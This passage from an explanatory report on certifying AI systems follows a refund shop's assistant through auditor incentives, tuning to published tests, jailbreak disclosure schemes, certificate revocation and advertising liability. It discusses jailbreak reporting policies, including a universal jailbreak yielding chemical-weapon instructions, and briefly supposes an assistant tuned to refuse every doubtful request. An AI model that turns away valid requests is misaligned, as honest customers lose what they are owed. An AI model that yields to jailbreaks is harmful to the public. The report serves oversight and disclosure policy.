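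| Deployer, here the shop | Requests, payments and complaints, but no weights | None | Wants to stop wrong payments, but gains from wrong refusals |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Partial, because the client can hire somebody else | Wants a good reputation but also repeat business |
| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of the seller, but open to political pressure | Answers to the public, with little reward for speed |

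The shop's incentives differ by indicator. It loses €80 on a typical unauthorised refund, so it has good reason to count those refunds honestly for its own use. But it keeps the money when the assistant refuses a valid claim, so an outsider should measure wrong refusals first.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private auditors. It cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. Private firms can also pay higher salaries than public agencies and expand more easily. The argument assumes that somebody manages the auditors' conflicts of interest, which experience elsewhere has shown to be very important.

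Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits differ in many ways, but a certifier could copy all three measures.

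The refund shop could divide the work. Its provider would announce model changes, and the shop would keep complete records. An auditor whom the shop did not choose would draw and judge the sealed sample, and a public body or industry register would publish the result. This requires more coordination than a single monitor, and Rao and colleagues report a complaint that outside evaluations are often one-off. A register would also need buyers or insurers who refuse systems with an expired entry. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues more generally that a certification label has force only through the market and policy conditions around it.

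### Tuning to the published target

Once a company needs a good result on a measurement to sell its product, it has a reason to improve that result by any means available. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target.

A company can get a misleading pass without cheating. Suppose the auditor publishes a test of 299 cases and allows no failures. The company tries 20 versions of its prompt on the test, each with a true failure rate of 1%. If their failures are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. An employee who picks that version may honestly believe it is better, although it will fail on 1% of real requests, as the others would.

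Keeping the test cases secret prevents this, and a sealed audit gives stronger protection because its cases come from live requests made after the shop chose its prompt. The shop can still tune the assistant to the definition of a failure. It could make the assistant refuse every doubtful request, which reduces unauthorised refunds but also turns away honest customers. It could also reclassify difficult requests as "enquiries", which the audit does not count.

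*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for AI systems, the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS), that includes several defences against such tuning. A system must reach a separate minimum on each of five scores. Each score must rest on evidence that others can check, and regulators can raise a threshold once they see companies gaming it.

The separate minimums would stop the shop from trading wrong payments for wrong refusals, provided that one of the scores covers refusals. Raising a threshold is less satisfactory, because it makes results from different years hard to compare and can penalise honest companies too. Nobody has tested the proposal, and its formula has a flaw. It defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but approves systems whose scores are high enough, so the most dangerous systems would pass most easily unless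 the scale is reversed.

### Publishing weaknesses

If the shop finds a trick that makes the assistant pay out, its bank and regulator would want to know, but a public notice would also inform thieves. Suppose the trick costs the shop €4,000 a day and a repair takes two days. If the shop stays silent, it loses €8,000. If it publishes the method and ten times as many people use it, it loses €80,000. But if the shop stays silent and ten other shops use the same model and have the same weakness, those shops lose a total of €40,000 a day until they find it themselves.

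Warning the other shops privately avoids most of both losses. Security researchers have long handled flaws in ordinary software this way, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to do the same. Since 1988, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of software vulnerabilities to the affected companies and arranged publication after a repair.

AI companies currently offer much less. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports about biological and chemical weapons, but participants must agree not to discuss weaknesses without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed. The companies themselves also grade the severity of the reports. Several other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting schemes. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025 with evidence that a universal jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical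 weapon, the only response was an automated reply. Anthropic's newer scheme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and dangerous outputs should stay secret. They want researchers to be free to inform governments and other affected developers at once, and to describe the weakness in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. For the refund shop, such a tiered scheme could look like this:

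| When | Who receives the information | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Everyone | The certificate is suspended, and staff are deciding some refunds |
| Within a day | The provider, other shops that use the model, and the regulator | How the trick works and how much harm it does |
| After the repair, or after 90 days at the latest | Everyone | The class of attack, the dates, the losses and the time to repair |

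The shop should restrict payments before it changes the public notice, because attackers can infer from even the word "suspended" that some attack works.

The main disagreement is over the deadline for publication. Google has argued that disclosure schemes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. If so, publishing after 90 days would often expose a weakness that still exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The time needed for a fix probably varies between attacks, so a scheme could allow extensions if an outsider, rather than the developer, decides on them. No deadline helps much with models whose weights anyone can download. Such models are "impossible to retract", as a participant in the NIST workshops pointed out, so old copies will keep the weakness.

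Secrecy also affects the resilience signal, because if reports of successful attacks stay confidential forever, outsiders will see only the tests that a system passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took. Buyers would learn a lot about recovery time from these figures, which would not reveal how to carry out the attacks.

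### Revoking a certificate in public

When a certified system fails, everyone who relies on the certificate needs to find out. Under Saparning's proposal, the authority signs a digital certificate that contains the system's identity and permitted use, the version of the rules, any conditions, a digest of the audit records and an expiry date. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope, the discovery of false evidence or a change in the rules.

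The authority announces each revocation in a public transparency log, a list it can add to but can't secretly delete from. In a simple version, every new entry includes a digest of all earlier ones. If somebody deletes an old entry, the later digests no longer match, and anyone who saved one can prove that the log was changed. Hospitals, insurers and regulators can all consult the same record.

Saparning also lists the revocation status among the certificate's contents, but a file can't change after it is signed. A copy from June will still show "valid" in August, even if the authority revoked the certificate in July. Software that relies on the certificate therefore has to check the log, and the proposal does not discuss what happens if it never does.

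Web browsers face a similar problem when they check whether a website's certificate is still valid. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate that links the bank's name to a cryptographic key. If a thief steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, and the browser can find out by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by asking the issuer. But if no answer arrives, browsers have usually connected anyway, because otherwise a fault at the issuer would make thousands of websites unreachable. A thief who also controls the connection can therefore block the answer and keep using the stolen key.

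Yabing Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system in 2015 and found that browsers often did not check whether certificates had been revoked, and that no mobile browser checked. About 8% of the certificates websites were presenting had been revoked. The web also has transparency logs, but they record which certificates are issued, and other systems handle revocation.

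The industry has since relied more on short certificate lifetimes. Its rules have limited new certificates to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, offers certificates that last about six days. A stolen key soon stops working because its certificate expires, even if no browser checks for revocation.

The refund shop could combine short certificate lifetimes with an automatic status check. Suppose the authority revokes a 90-day certificate on day 10 because the assistant is making 200 wrong refunds a day. If the payment software checks only the expiry date, it will release another 16,000 wrong refunds over the remaining 80 days. If it requires a fresh signed status every 24 hours, it will release at most about 200. When no status arrives, the software must send refund requests to staff rather than pay them automatically. The shop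 would then depend on the authority's server, and a long outage would cause the same staff shortage as a real revocation.

A badge on the shop's website should also load its status from the register, and show "unknown" when it can't. A picture of a green tick stays green after a revocation, and anyone can copy it.

### Liability for misleading claims

A company that keeps a green tick on its website after a failed audit may face legal trouble as well as angry customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. The company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

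In 2025, the FTC applied these rules to Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, because its developers had built it for academic writing. Workado settled. Like the bad refund notice, the advertising allegedly presented a result for one kind of use as if it applied to all of them.

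The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents and give testimony before deciding whether to bring a case. A shop that advertised a certificate might have to produce records of the audits and alarms behind it. Such a demand does not show that the company misled anyone.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans displaying a trust mark without the necessary authorisation. It also bans a company from claiming that a public or private body has approved its product if the company does not comply with the terms of the approval. If the refund shop's certificate required the shop to remove the notice after an alarm, leaving it up could therefore be unlawful even though the original audit was genuine.

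A precise notice reduces this risk because the shop can produce evidence for each statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court by showing that it followed good practice. This defence would be weaker if the audit covered an older configuration or if the shop had ignored an alarm.

Monitoring can also create evidence against the company that pays for it. A company that reviews 50 cases a day will have dated records of when it learned of a problem, while a competitor that reviews none can say it didn't know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning by legal scholars that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, and they suspect that it also encourages companies to ignore jailbreak reports. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to avoid monitoring by making it compulsory, so that missing records count against a company,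 or by reducing penalties for companies that promptly report what they find. Reduced penalties should still leave a company responsible for a serious failure that it reported on time.
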